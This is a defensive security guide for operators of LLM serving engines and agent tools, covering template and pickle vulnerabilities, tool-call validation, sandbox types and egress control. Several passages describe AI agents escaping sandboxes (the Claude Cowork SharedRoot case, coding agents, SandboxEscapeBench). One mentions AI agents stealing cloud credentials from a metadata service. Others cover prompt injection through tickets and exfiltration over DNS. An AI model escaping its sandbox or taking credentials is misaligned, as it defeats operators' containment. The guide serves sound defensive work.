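The chat template specifies how the engine combines a conversation into a single prompt, and it usually comes with the model. Many engines process it with Jinja, a template language that has loops and conditions and can reach Python objects. SGLang, an open-source serving engine, processed these templates without Jinja's sandbox in its reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance to a query. An attacker could publish a model file with a malicious template, and the attacker's code would run on the server once an operator loaded the model and a request reached that function. CERT/CC, a centre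 at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, published this flaw as CVE-2026-5760 in April 2026. The Hacker News (2026) noted that CVE-2024-34359, a 2024 flaw in the llama_cpp_python package, belonged to the same class.

CERT/CC recommended switching to Jinja's ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment. According to Jinja's documentation, the sandbox prevents access to private and internal attributes by default, and the immutable version also stops templates from modifying lists and dictionaries.

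Another such input is pickle, a format Python programs use to save and exchange objects. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include function calls, so loading an attacker's pickle can run the attacker's code. CERT/CC therefore recommends data formats such as JSON, XML or msgpack instead.

SGLang's developers first tried to make pickle safer. In March 2026 they merged *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026) to address three pickle flaws, each rated 9.8. The change replaced ordinary pickle loading with SafeUnpickler, an existing loader in the project that restricts what a pickle can call. Four months later, CERT/CC reported that attackers could bypass SafeUnpickler because its denylist was incomplete. This flaw, CVE-2026-15969, is in a function that loads adapters, which are small additions to a model's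 weights, and attackers can exploit it without logging in.

A denylist of functions that a pickle may not call is safe only if it covers every dangerous function in Python and in every installed package, including those that future updates add. An allowlist permits only the few types that a message needs. Omissions from an allowlist are also easier to notice because they make legitimate messages fail, whereas a denylist that omits a dangerous function appears to work until an attacker finds the gap.

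CERT/CC's notice also covers CVE-2026-15976, in which SGLang could fall back to loading model weights with PyTorch's protection against unsafe pickles turned off. The dangerous method in the Qwen3-Coder parser was also a fallback, so operators who review such code should pay particular attention to what it does after the normal method fails.

vLLM's CVE-2026-41523 involved an allowlist that could disappear. Some models' configuration files name an activation function, a small mathematical function inside the network. vLLM loads this function by name, and it checked that the name began with "torch.nn.modules.", which limited the choice to PyTorch's own components. But the developers wrote the check as an assert statement, which programmers normally use to catch their own errors during development. Python removes assert statements when it runs in optimised mode. Without the check, a model's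 publisher could make vLLM load other code.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50140 · Pypi · Vllm* (2026) says an attack requires the operator to load the malicious model, run vLLM in optimised mode, and use a cross-encoder, a model that scores pairs of texts. These conditions make an attack less likely than in the other cases. The same advisory warns that about 20 places in vLLM call the underlying loading function, which does no checking of its own, so new code that calls it could repeat the mistake. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-41523* reports that vLLM 0.22.0 replaces the assert with an explicit check that raises an error. Until they upgrade, operators can turn off optimised mode.

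### Inputs that stop the server

An attacker can also take a service down without running any code on it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026) describes one such flaw in vLLM, CVE-2025-61620. Clients could send their own chat template with a request, and a template with enough nested loops could use up the server's processor time or memory. A client could get around a block on the chat_template parameter by putting the template inside chat_template_kwargs, whose contents overwrote the server's own settings. Jinja's sandbox does not prevent this, and its documentation tells developers to set separate limits on processor time and memory.

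CVE-2025-62426 involved the same second parameter. vLLM passed its contents to an internal function without checking which options they set. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026), a client could use it to switch on tokenization, which splits text into the units a model reads, at an unexpected point. With a long enough input, this blocked the server's event loop, which handles requests in turn, so all other users had to wait.

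In the support service, the chat application should build each request to vLLM from scratch and include only the fields it needs. If it copies whatever fields a browser sends, a staff member could set these parameters too.

### Patch status

| Flaw | Software and input | Severity | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CVE-2025-9141** | vLLM, tool-call arguments | 8.8 | 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 | 0.10.1.1 |
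| **CVE-2025-61620** | vLLM, chat template in a request | 6.5 | 0.5.1 to 0.10.2 | 0.11.0 |
| **CVE-2025-62426** | vLLM, template options in a request | 6.5 | 0.5.5 to 0.11.0 | 0.11.1 |
| **CVE-2026-41523** | vLLM, model configuration file | 7.5 | Before 0.22.0 | 0.22.0 |
| **CVE-2026-5760** | SGLang, chat template in a model file | 9.8 | Before 0.5.11 | 0.5.11, though sources disagree |
| **CVE-2026-15969** | SGLang, adapter sent to the server | 9.8 | Up to 0.5.15 | None listed in early August 2026 |

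vLLM 0.22.0 or later includes all four vLLM fixes. Operators who get vLLM as part of another product need that vendor's update, and its version numbers may differ. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, shows that CVE-2026-41523 affected Red Hat's AI Inference Server, for example, and links to Red Hat's own updates.

Records conflict on whether SGLang's template flaw has been fixed. CERT/CC had received no response or patch when it last updated its notice on 27 April 2026. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* says that the project merged a fix two days later and included it in version 0.5.11. Wiz labels that page as AI-generated, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), the official record, refers to the same code change. The security company Snyk still listed no fixed version in May. To find out whether an installed copy has the fix, an operator can check whether its reranking code uses the sandboxed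 environment.

For the adapter flaw, OSV's *CVE-2026-15969* (2026) lists 0.5.15 as the last affected version and does not list a fixed one. CERT/CC advises operators to keep SGLang off untrusted networks, disable unused functions, and turn off the SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC setting. The maintainers have started to replace pickle with msgpack, but that setting was still on by default at the end of July. Operators should look for a newer release before relying on these measures.

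### Taking one malformed call through the checks

Suppose a support employee asks for a summary of ticket T-48213. The company's lookup tool takes two string arguments, the ticket number and the section to return ("summary" or "full"). The model chooses the right values but leaves out the first argument's closing tag.

This is a realistic error. *[Tool Parser] Qwen3Coder* (ec-jt, 2026) proposes a fix for a case in which vLLM's Qwen3-Coder parser could read the next argument's opening tag as part of the previous value. In the example, the ticket number becomes one long string containing "T-48213", a stray tag and the word "summary", and the section argument is missing.

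**Size and time limits** come first, because even a safe parser can run out of memory. A ticket lookup needs perhaps a hundred characters, so the company could refuse anything above 2,000. The interpreter needs a higher limit because its argument is a whole program. The company should also limit how deeply lists are nested and how many calls one response contains. It can run the parser in a separate process and stop it after a second, since a timer inside a busy process may not run. The reverse proxy needs its own limits on incoming requests. NVD's *CVE-2025-48956 Detail* describes how one request with an extremely large header could exhaust the server's memory, a flaw vLLM also fixed in 0.10.1.1. The malformed call is short enough to pass the size limits.

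**A data-only parser** then reads the text without running any of it. Most formats need only an ordinary JSON or tag parser, but calls written as Python code can be read this way too. For models that write such calls, vLLM's parser turns the text into a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure without running it, and raises an error if that structure is unexpected. Similar code in EasyDeL, another machine-learning library, accepts only constants, dictionaries and lists as argument values. The malformed call also gets through this check, and although the parser has misread it, the result is only text.

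Some parsers repair calls as they read them, which can be risky. vLLM corrects raw line breaks inside strings, which would otherwise make a Python-style call unreadable, without changing the argument's value. One of vllm-mlx's parsers adds missing closing tags when the model's output stops partway through. If ticket numbers vary in length and the output stops at "T-4821" before the number is complete, the repaired call could retrieve a different customer's ticket. It is safer to refuse a truncated call and let the model try again.

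**Schema validation** catches the error by comparing the parsed call with the tool's schema. The validator should use the operator's own copy of the schema, because a client could have loosened the rules in a copy it supplied. vLLM recommends strict schemas that forbid extra arguments and mark every argument as required, but allow empty values for optional ones. The malformed call fails because the section is missing. Its ticket number also fails if the schema requires "T-" followed by five digits.

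The company has to write that second rule carefully. In JSON Schema, the usual language for these definitions, a pattern matches if it appears anywhere in the value, unless the author anchors it to the beginning and end. The malformed value contains "T-48213", so an unanchored pattern would accept it.

**Refusing unknown types** is easiest when the service starts, before any call arrives. The service can then reject every tool definition that has an argument with a missing or unfamiliar type. Both arguments in the example have types, so they pass this check. If the ticket number had no type, the old vLLM parser would have tried the value as JSON and then passed it to eval(). The stray tag is not valid Python, so eval() would have failed and the parser would have kept the value as a string. The parser would have handled most ordinary text the same way, so without an attack the service could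 have appeared to work normally.

After rejecting the call, the validator sends the model a short error message that lists the faulty arguments. The model can then rewrite the call, up to a fixed number of attempts.

**A parser process with few rights**, like the unprivileged child process in OpenSSH, limits the damage if one of these checks is flawed. The process only receives text and returns a structured call, so it needs no network access, credentials or stored files. An attacker who took it over could read the text it receives and invent tool calls, but the tool broker would still have to check those calls. If a malformed call crashed the parser, one request would fail and the server would keep running.

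This last measure, separating vLLM's parsers from the serving process, takes the most work. The company would have to get the model's raw text out of vLLM, parse it elsewhere, and keep up with changes in each model's format. A small company may reasonably keep vLLM's parser, install updates quickly, and validate every call again in the broker. The broker's check would catch the malformed ticket number, but it would not have stopped CVE-2025-9141, because eval() ran before the broker received anything. The broker should also validate the exact structured call it passes to the tool. If it checks the raw text and the tool parses that text again, the two may read it differently.

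### What constrained decoding guarantees

An operator can also prevent the model from writing many malformed calls. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. With grammar-constrained decoding, the engine turns the schema into rules about which text can follow which. At each step, it removes the tokens that would break those rules and chooses from the rest. If the schema allows only "summary" or "full", the model cannot write "everything". In the example, the model could not have left out the closing tag if the rules had covered the tags as well as the values.

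vLLM applies these constraints when a request names a particular tool or requires the model to call one. When the model is free to decide, which is the usual arrangement for a chat service, vLLM constrains the arguments only if at least one tool has its "strict" option switched on and the selected parser supports the feature. A global setting, on by default, can also turn it off.

Operators may not notice when the constraints are missing. According to NVIDIA's documentation for Dynamo, software that coordinates serving engines, parsers without support fall back to best-effort parsing instead of rejecting the request. The company should test its own configuration with a schema that the model is likely to break.

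The constraints can also add several seconds to the first request that uses a schema, according to vLLM, because the engine has to compile it. The engine keeps the result for later requests, but clients that can send their own schemas can make the server compile repeatedly by sending a new one each time.

The parser needs its checks even when the constraints apply. A limit on output length can cut a call off in the middle, and an untyped argument, the condition behind CVE-2025-9141, gives the engine very little to enforce.

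Above all, constrained decoding controls the form of a call, not its effect. A ticket number that fits the schema may still belong to the wrong customer, so the broker must check it. The interpreter's schema is even less restrictive because it requires only a string of Python code, which could add up refunds or search the machine for passwords.

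## Choosing a sandbox for code and tool processes

A sandbox limits which files, devices, networks and system calls a program can use. The support company needs one for its Python interpreter because a call to the interpreter can contain any program. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that filters that inspect an agent's commands are not enough, because once a command starts another program, the filter cannot monitor or control what that program does. Operating system rules apply to every program, however it started.

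Sandboxes differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and enforces permissions. A program makes a system call to have the kernel do something, such as open a file. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a flaw in the code behind any of them may give a program rights it should not have. An operator comparing sandboxes should therefore ask which kernel handles the untrusted program's system calls and what else the program can reach.

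### Operating-system rules on a process

The lightest option runs the tool as an ordinary process and has the kernel block some of its requests. On Linux, seccomp filters system calls, and bubblewrap restricts which files a process can see. macOS has a similar feature called Seatbelt. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes an open-source tool, sandbox-runtime, that uses bubblewrap and Seatbelt to enforce a list of permitted paths and sends network traffic through a proxy.

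These rules add little overhead because nothing has to boot. *Sandlock* (2026) proposes a sandbox of this kind that needs no administrator rights and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds and run at close to normal speed. It argues that setting up a container or virtual machine can be excessive for a Python call that lasts 50 milliseconds. Sandlock also aims to let the operator preview a program's file changes before keeping or discarding them.

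An attacker can escape by finding a harmful action that the rules don't forbid or by exploiting a flaw in the host's kernel. A successful kernel exploit usually gives the attacker control of the whole machine. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, researchers also got out of the sandboxes of three coding agents, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, without breaking the sandbox itself. This kind of escape can happen when programs on the host trust files that came from inside the sandbox, which a later section covers.

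This option suits the support service's ticket lookup, because the company has reviewed the tool's code and the tool needs only a few files and one database connection.

### Containers

A container combines several kernel features. Namespaces give a group of processes their own view of the files, the network and other running processes. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time they can use. Seccomp blocks some system calls, about 44 in Docker's default profile. The remaining calls go straight to the host's kernel, which every container on the machine shares.

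Much of the protection depends on the settings. Anthropic gives an example of a hardened container, and the company could use most of it for the interpreter:

- The container runs as an ordinary user, gives up all of Linux's special administrator rights and cannot regain them. (Linux calls these rights "capabilities", a third meaning of the word.)
- Its main filesystem is read-only, and its temporary files disappear when it stops.
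- It has no network connection, except through a socket to a proxy if the operator adds one.
- It can use at most 2 GB of memory, two processor cores and 100 processes, so a runaway program can't exhaust the machine.

The company should also mount only the spreadsheet for the current job. It must never mount Docker's control socket, which would let code running in the interpreter start new containers.

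Containers run most Linux programs without changes. Attackers can exploit kernel flaws, careless settings and the software that sets containers up. In November 2025, the maintainers of runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, disclosed three flaws (CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881) that could let an attacker break out of a container. The attacks depended on influencing how a container started, for example through a malicious image, the package of files it starts from. The company can reduce this risk by building the interpreter's image itself and never letting a request choose another. Models may also find such weaknesses without a human attacker's help, and the SandboxEscapeBench benchmark tests for this.

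### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, adds a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program. When code in the container makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry usually handles it without involving the host's kernel. An attacker has to find a flaw in the Sentry first, and then attack the host through the limited set of system calls that the Sentry itself can make.

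The slowdown depends on what the program does. According to Anthropic, pure computation runs at about normal speed and simple system calls take about twice as long, but programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of AI agents in healthcare, reports smaller slowdowns of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20% to 40% for reading files in sequence. These figures are compatible because reading one large file requires far fewer system calls than opening thousands of small ones.

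Adding up refunds is mostly computation, so gVisor should barely slow it. Loading Python's data libraries should slow down more, because Python opens many small files to load them. The company can hide that delay by starting sandboxes before anyone needs them.

gVisor also doesn't reproduce every detail of Linux. *Sandlock* cites problems with build tools that rely on subtle behaviour of particular system calls. As for escapes, CVE-2018-16359 affected an early version whose outer filter permitted a system call that could rename files on the host. Anthropic runs code for claude.ai, its chat service, in gVisor containers. In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company reports that gVisor, seccomp and its hypervisors have been dependable, while a proxy it wrote itself failed.

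### MicroVMs

A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. The processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's, and a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, provides the guest with simulated disks and network cards. A microVM is a VM with most of those devices removed, which leaves an attacker less code to target and lets it start faster. Firecracker, which Amazon built for short cloud jobs, is the best-known monitor for microVMs. Kata Containers runs containers inside lightweight VMs, so operators can keep their usual container tools.

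An attacker who takes over the guest kernel is still inside the VM. To get out, they need a flaw in the monitor or the host's virtualisation code, or something useful that the host has shared with the guest.

Anthropic states that Firecracker can boot a VM in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead. Firecracker's developers published those figures in 2020, so operators should treat them as historical. The 5 MiB covers only the monitor, not the memory that the guest's kernel and programs use. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that runs every agent job in its own Firecracker VM, and gives a rougher boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The system uses Firecracker partly because the host can control exactly which communication channels the guest receives.

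Most programs work because the guest runs a real Linux kernel, but the host must support hardware virtualisation, which many rented cloud servers do not offer. Compatibility also varies between products. *SideKernel* (2026) tested five sandboxes for coding agents on macOS on 23 capabilities. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19 tests, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. SideKernel's developers tested their own product and caution that the results don't generalise beyond the tasks they chose. An operator should try its own workload before choosing a product.

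MicroVMs have also had flaws at the boundary. CVE-2019-18960 was a memory error in the channel between guest and host in two early Firecracker versions. CVE-2020-2026 let a compromised guest make Kata's software on the host mount the guest's files wherever the attacker chose. Anthropic therefore warns that VMs are not automatically more secure than gVisor.

### WebAssembly and Pyodide

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format first created for web browsers. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can call only the functions that the surrounding software gives it, so it can't make system calls directly. Pyodide is a version of Python that runs as WebAssembly.

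EmbeddedLLM's gateway uses Pyodide for its code interpreter. According to EmbeddedLLM's *Built-in Tools*, the code has no direct access to the host's files and its running time is limited. The code can make web requests, which operators can restrict through a policy file.

The first start may download about 400 MB. To run several calls in parallel, the operator needs at least two workers, and each loads its own copy of Pyodide, which increases memory use and start-up time. These workers rely on a feature that EmbeddedLLM labels experimental. Pyodide also can't install every Python package, because any part of a package not written in Python must have a WebAssembly version.

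Each call gets fresh top-level variables, but the gateway may reuse the same Python interpreter for the next call. Python keeps imported modules in memory, so one user's code could alter a module or leave data in it before another user's code runs. A company whose staff can all see the same tickets might accept that risk, but two tenants should not share an interpreter. An operator reading the logs could easily miss the problem, since the gateway reports a "container_id" such as "pyodide-worker-1" even though Pyodide is not a container.

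The other weak point is the JavaScript program that hosts Pyodide. Pyodide lets Python code call JavaScript. A browser restricts what that JavaScript can do, but on a server it may be able to read files and start programs. In January 2026, the security company Cyera disclosed that a malicious formula in Grist, an open-source spreadsheet application, could use Pyodide to run commands on the server (CVE-2026-24002). Grist's developers responded by running Pyodide under Deno, a JavaScript runtime that blocks code from reading files or starting programs unless the operator permits it. The gateway runs Pyodide in a separate local service, which an operator should put in a hardened container.

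### Comparing the options

| Sandbox | What an attacker must defeat | Start-up | Extra memory | Compatibility | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operating-system rules** | The rules or the host's kernel | Under 10 ms (Sandlock's design goal) | Very little | High | Escapes from three coding agents that left the sandbox itself intact |
| **Container** | The settings, the container software or the host's kernel | Usually under a second if the image is already on the machine | Small | High | The three runc flaws of 2025 |
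| **gVisor** | The Sentry, then the host through a limited set of calls | Similar to a container | The Sentry's own memory | Good, but slow with many small files | CVE-2018-16359 |
| **MicroVM** | The monitor, the host's virtualisation code or anything the host shares | Under 125 ms (historical, 2020) | Under 5 MiB for the monitor (historical, 2020), plus the guest's kernel | High, but needs hardware virtualisation | CVE-2020-2026 in Kata |
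| **Pyodide** | The WebAssembly runtime or the JavaScript around it | Must load a whole Python runtime | One runtime per worker | Limited to packages that support it | CVE-2026-24002 in Grist |

### What crossed the boundary in Claude Cowork

A case from July 2026 shows why an operator needs to examine what a VM shares with its host. On a Mac, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, ran the model's code inside a Linux VM and shared the folders the user selected with it. Researchers at the security company Accomplish AI reported that after they connected one folder and sent one short message, the agent read and wrote files all over the Mac. They called the attack SharedRoot.

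Press reports traced the escape to CVE-2026-46331, a flaw in the Linux kernel's network traffic management. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, gives its severity as 7.8 and says developers fixed it in mid-June. But the flaw was in the guest's kernel, where it let an ordinary user become root, the Linux administrator account. A root user inside a VM is normally still confined to it.

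Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI told The Hacker News (*Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM*, 2026) that Cowork shared the Mac's entire filesystem with the VM, with write access. Cowork hid this share from everyone in the VM except root, but once the agent had become root, it could use any file that the logged-in Mac user could. The exposure came from this configuration, and the researchers did not report any flaw in Apple's virtualisation software.

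Anthropic had written, in its account of how it contains Claude, that Cowork mounted only the selected workspace and a settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". If the researchers are right, this was true for ordinary users inside the VM but not for root. The security firm Pluto Security had earlier found that Cowork's main service inside the VM ran as root with several protections switched off, and concluded that the VM itself was the security boundary. Relying on the VM in this way is reasonable only if the operator assumes that an attacker will become root inside it.

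Accomplish AI proposed two kinds of fix. The first makes it harder to become root, for example by preventing ordinary users from creating namespaces and stopping the kernel from loading extra modules automatically. The other is to share only the folders the user has connected, or at least make the wider share read-only. This second fix is more important. Yomtov argued that similar kernel flaws appear regularly, so an operator who relies on patches is always "one bug behind". If only the connected folders were shared, an attacker who exploited the next flaw would control the VM but could reach nothing outside those folders.

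Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not issue a direct fix, according to The Hacker News. The next version of Cowork ran code in the cloud by default, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* now says sessions run on the company's servers. Users who run the agent locally remain exposed, according to The Hacker News and The Next Web. Accomplish AI's figure of about 500,000 affected users counts people who were exposed, and SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) reports no confirmed attacks.

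Researchers at another company, Armadin, reported a separate problem in Cowork for Windows the same month. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) explains that a program already running on the host could send the VM commands to run as root and could lift the VM's network restrictions. This attack goes from the host into the VM, the reverse of SharedRoot. Anthropic did not consider it a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. On a server, though, several programs may share the host, so only the tool broker should be able to reach the interface that starts sandbox jobs.

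### Hardened containers or microVMs

The argument for microVMs over containers is that each microVM has its own kernel, while containers share the host's. A flaw in the host's kernel that an attacker can reach from one container puts every container on the machine at risk. The same flaw in a microVM's kernel exposes only that VM, and the attacker needs a second weakness to go further. NVIDIA recommends separating the sandbox's kernel from the host's with a microVM, Kata or a full VM. Modern microVMs also start quickly enough that an operator can give each job its own and discard it afterwards.

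One argument for hardened containers is that NVIDIA recommends this separation but requires limits on network access and file writes. A container with no network, no special rights and one mounted spreadsheet meets most of those requirements, while a carelessly configured VM may not, as SharedRoot showed. A hardened container would probably have blocked the first step of that attack, because Docker's default filter stops ordinary programs from creating the namespaces the attack needed.

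Containers are also easier to run and monitor. An operations team can use its existing tools, and security software on the host can monitor the processes inside. Anthropic's corporate customers complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's VM, and the event logs that Anthropic now exports are not a substitute for live monitoring. A VM can also introduce new failures. In the first version of Cowork, any failure during VM startup made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the VM and left only code execution inside.

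The support company's choice of sandbox depends mostly on what else is on the machine. It already plans to run the interpreter on a separate machine from vLLM and the ticket database, so an attacker who broke out of a container would reach only other staff members' current spreadsheets. Hardened containers under gVisor are a sensible choice there because they protect the host's kernel, work on rented servers without hardware virtualisation, and hardly slow down spreadsheet calculations. If the personnel department or an outside customer later shares the machine, the company should give each tenant its own VM. An ordinary container is acceptable for the reviewed ticket lookup but a poor choice for code the model writes.

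### Sizing the pool

The company also has to decide how many sandboxes to run. The example below uses assumed figures, which the company should replace with its own measurements.

At the busiest time of day, each of the 200 staff starts one interpreter session per hour. A session keeps its sandbox for six minutes on average, including time the employee spends reading or typing. The average number of sessions open at once is the arrival rate multiplied by the duration, which is 20 (200 per hour × 0.1 hours). If sessions start independently of each other, the number will exceed 30 only about 1% of the time, so the company sets a limit of 30 and makes further requests wait. It also keeps three unused sandboxes ready, for a total of 33 sandboxes.

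Memory matters more than processor time here. *TideSand* (2026), a study of how agents share computing resources, measured sandboxes that used the processor in short bursts but kept their memory between bursts. If each of the company's 30 sessions runs code 5% of the time, an average of one or two will be running code at any moment. An eight-core machine could run four at the full two-core limit, but it needs enough memory for all 33.

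The table assumes that Python, its libraries and a spreadsheet need 512 MiB. The overheads for containers and gVisor are rough allowances. The figure for microVMs is Firecracker's historical 5 MiB plus an assumed 128 MiB for the guest's kernel and system software.

| | Container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Python, libraries and spreadsheet** | 512 MiB | 512 MiB | 512 MiB |
| **Overhead of the sandbox** | 10 MiB | 50 MiB | 133 MiB |
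| **Total for 33 sandboxes** | 16.8 GiB | 18.1 GiB | 20.8 GiB |

A server with 32 GiB could handle any of the three. The size of each VM and how long sandboxes stay open affect the total far more. Cowork's VM had 4 GB of memory, according to Pluto Security, and 33 VMs of that size would need 132 GB. If sessions kept their sandboxes for an hour instead of six minutes, an average of 200 would be open, and microVMs would need about 126 GiB. The company should close idle sandboxes promptly before it considers a lighter kind of isolation.

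Larger services can also reclaim memory while the model is generating text. *TideSand* describes AgentZip, which compresses the memory of waiting sandboxes and restores it shortly before they need it. AgentZip saves some of this memory by sharing data that several sandboxes have in common. Memory sharing of this kind has let attackers use timing to infer another program's data, a risk that a company with 33 sandboxes does not need to take.

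To estimate start-up delay, we assume the sandbox takes 0.3 seconds to start, Python's data libraries take 1.5 seconds to load, and copying in the spreadsheet takes 0.1 seconds. An answer that uses the interpreter calls it twice on average.

| | Started on demand | Pre-started |
|---|---|---|
| **One sandbox per session, first answer** | 1.9 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| **One sandbox per session, later answers** | No added delay | No added delay |
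| **New sandbox for every call, each answer** | 3.8 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

*Caging the Agents* puts model response time at 0.5 to 3 seconds, so a delay of 1.9 seconds would be noticeable. Most of that delay comes from loading libraries, so a faster sandbox alone would help very little. Loading could take even longer under gVisor.

A new session starts every 18 seconds on average, and a replacement sandbox takes 1.8 seconds to prepare, so three spares are normally enough. If a manager asked ten people to check their refunds at once, seven would wait about two seconds, or longer if the machine were busy.

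Pre-starting helps only if the sandbox already has the right packages. *Readie* (2026), a study of start-up delays in code sandboxes, found that agents imported new packages after their first turn in 30.8% of sessions. If the same share of the company's sessions each needed a five-second installation, this would add about 1.5 seconds to the average session. The company's jobs are more predictable than those of general-purpose agents, so it can include a fixed set of packages in the image. The interpreter then doesn't need network access to download them.

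Readie also reports that restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a running sandbox's memory, is faster than loading packages from disk. The operator must take the snapshot before any user's data enters the sandbox, because every copy will contain whatever was in memory. Each copy also needs fresh random numbers after it starts, or several sandboxes could generate the same secret keys. Any pre-started sandbox should serve one session and then be deleted.

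### Tools that need a GPU

Access to a graphics processor (GPU) weakens several of these sandboxes. A container that uses a GPU needs access to the host's GPU driver, a large and complicated program that runs partly inside the kernel. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to NVIDIA's GPUs, also runs with administrator rights on the host while a container is starting. An attacker can therefore target both the driver and the toolkit, which a job without a GPU would not expose.

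In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0. When a container started, a privileged helper on the host accepted settings from the container's image. A malicious image could use them to make the helper run the attacker's code, giving the attacker control of the host. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. An earlier flaw, CVE-2024-0132, could give a malicious image access to the host's files. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, so it issued a second in early 2025 under a new identifier, CVE-2025-23359.

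In all three cases the attacker had to control the image. A service that lets customers bring their own images is therefore much more exposed than one that runs model-written code in an image the operator built. The driver is a target in both kinds of service, since any code with GPU access can send it requests.

gVisor doesn't remove this problem. It can pass selected GPU requests through to the host's driver, but a flaw in the driver's handling of those requests is still within reach. A VM offers better separation if the operator assigns it an entire GPU, because the driver then runs in the guest. That GPU is unavailable to other VMs in the meantime, which is expensive. The original Firecracker design had no GPU support, so operators who take this approach generally use Kata with a different monitor, or a full VM.

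The support company can avoid the question because adding up refunds doesn't require a GPU. It should install neither the driver nor the toolkit on the interpreter's machine. If staff later need a tool that requires a GPU, such as one that transcribes recorded calls, the company should run it as a separate service with its own GPU and give the interpreter no access to it.

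## Limiting what a sandbox can reach over the network

A sandbox can keep a program away from the host's files and still let it connect to every other machine nearby. vLLM's demonstration Python tool works this way by default. Its code runs in a Docker container, but vLLM warns that the container inherits whatever network settings Docker uses on the host.

Code in the container may be able to reach the office network, internal services, PyTorch's unprotected ports and the cloud metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254. Programs on a rented machine use the metadata service to look up the machine's settings, and often to get temporary credentials for the operator's cloud account. An attacker who injects an instruction into a support ticket could choose what the code connects to.

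Operators who don't need the tool can switch it off by leaving `code_interpreter` out of the `VLLM_GPT_OSS_SYSTEM_TOOL_MCP_LABELS` setting. Operators who keep it have to restrict its network access themselves. The steps below start with no network access and add only what a tool requires.

### Deny all egress

The operator should block all egress, which is network traffic leaving the sandbox, and then add exceptions one at a time. This stops the model's code from uploading a spreadsheet, scanning the office network or downloading an attacker's program.

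The effect of blocking network access depends on the job. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), an article for the cloud company Vercel, lists ordinary tasks that fail without a connection, such as installing a package, querying a database or calling an AI model. The support company's interpreter is barely affected, because its spreadsheet and packages are already in the sandbox.

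Operators should check what their platform does by default. Vercel Sandbox, a hosted service that runs code in microVMs, allows unrestricted internet access unless the operator sets a policy, according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*. An empty allowlist in Vercel Sandbox blocks everything, even if the policy also lists forbidden addresses. Other products may treat empty allowlists differently, and Tuttle mentions some that let everything through.

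The rules must also sit outside the sandbox, where the code can't change them. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, so it still applies if the code becomes root inside the microVM.

Some jobs need a network connection only during setup. Vercel lets an operator leave the network open while trusted commands install packages, then close it before any untrusted code runs. The operator should confirm that the network is closed before running that code, because a failed update could leave it open.

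### Block metadata and private addresses

An operator who permits any outside connections should block the private ranges that organisations use for internal machines, mainly 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16, as well as 169.254.0.0/16, which contains the metadata address. The operator should also block the IPv6 equivalents.

This step stops code in the sandbox from exploiting its position inside the operator's network. The metadata service is a realistic target. According to OpenAI, the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 (covered later in this section) collected temporary cloud credentials from the metadata service on Hugging Face's servers.

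The firewall has to check the IP address that the program connects to, because anyone who owns a domain name can point it at a private address. On Vercel, a blocked address range overrides any domain or range the operator has allowed. Code can reach every machine in an allowed range regardless of the domain rules, so operators need to choose these ranges carefully.

Blocking these addresses breaks tools that depend on internal services or get their credentials from the metadata service. Each exception for these tools should cover one address and one port. The ticket lookup, for example, needs only the database server's address and port.

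### Control name resolution

Before a program can connect to a website, it looks up the site's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS). Firewalls often allow these lookups even when they block all other traffic, because so much software depends on DNS.

A DNS lookup can carry data. Other DNS servers pass the request to the one responsible for the domain, so an attacker who owns a domain can see the names that programs look up under it. Code in a sandbox can put stolen data into such a name, and the attacker can send instructions back in the reply.

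Researchers have found this kind of leak in two hosted code interpreters. One is AgentCore Code Interpreter from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs code in Firecracker microVMs. AWS had advertised the interpreter's "Sandbox" mode as "complete isolation with no external access". In September 2025, the security company BeyondTrust told AWS that this mode still let DNS lookups out. BeyondTrust (2026) showed that an attacker could use these lookups to control the interpreter remotely and copy files from any AWS storage the interpreter had permission to read. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported the same leak.

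AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it about two weeks later, and announced in December that it would correct the documentation instead. It said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that this mode needed DNS to reach its storage service. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the leak a month later.

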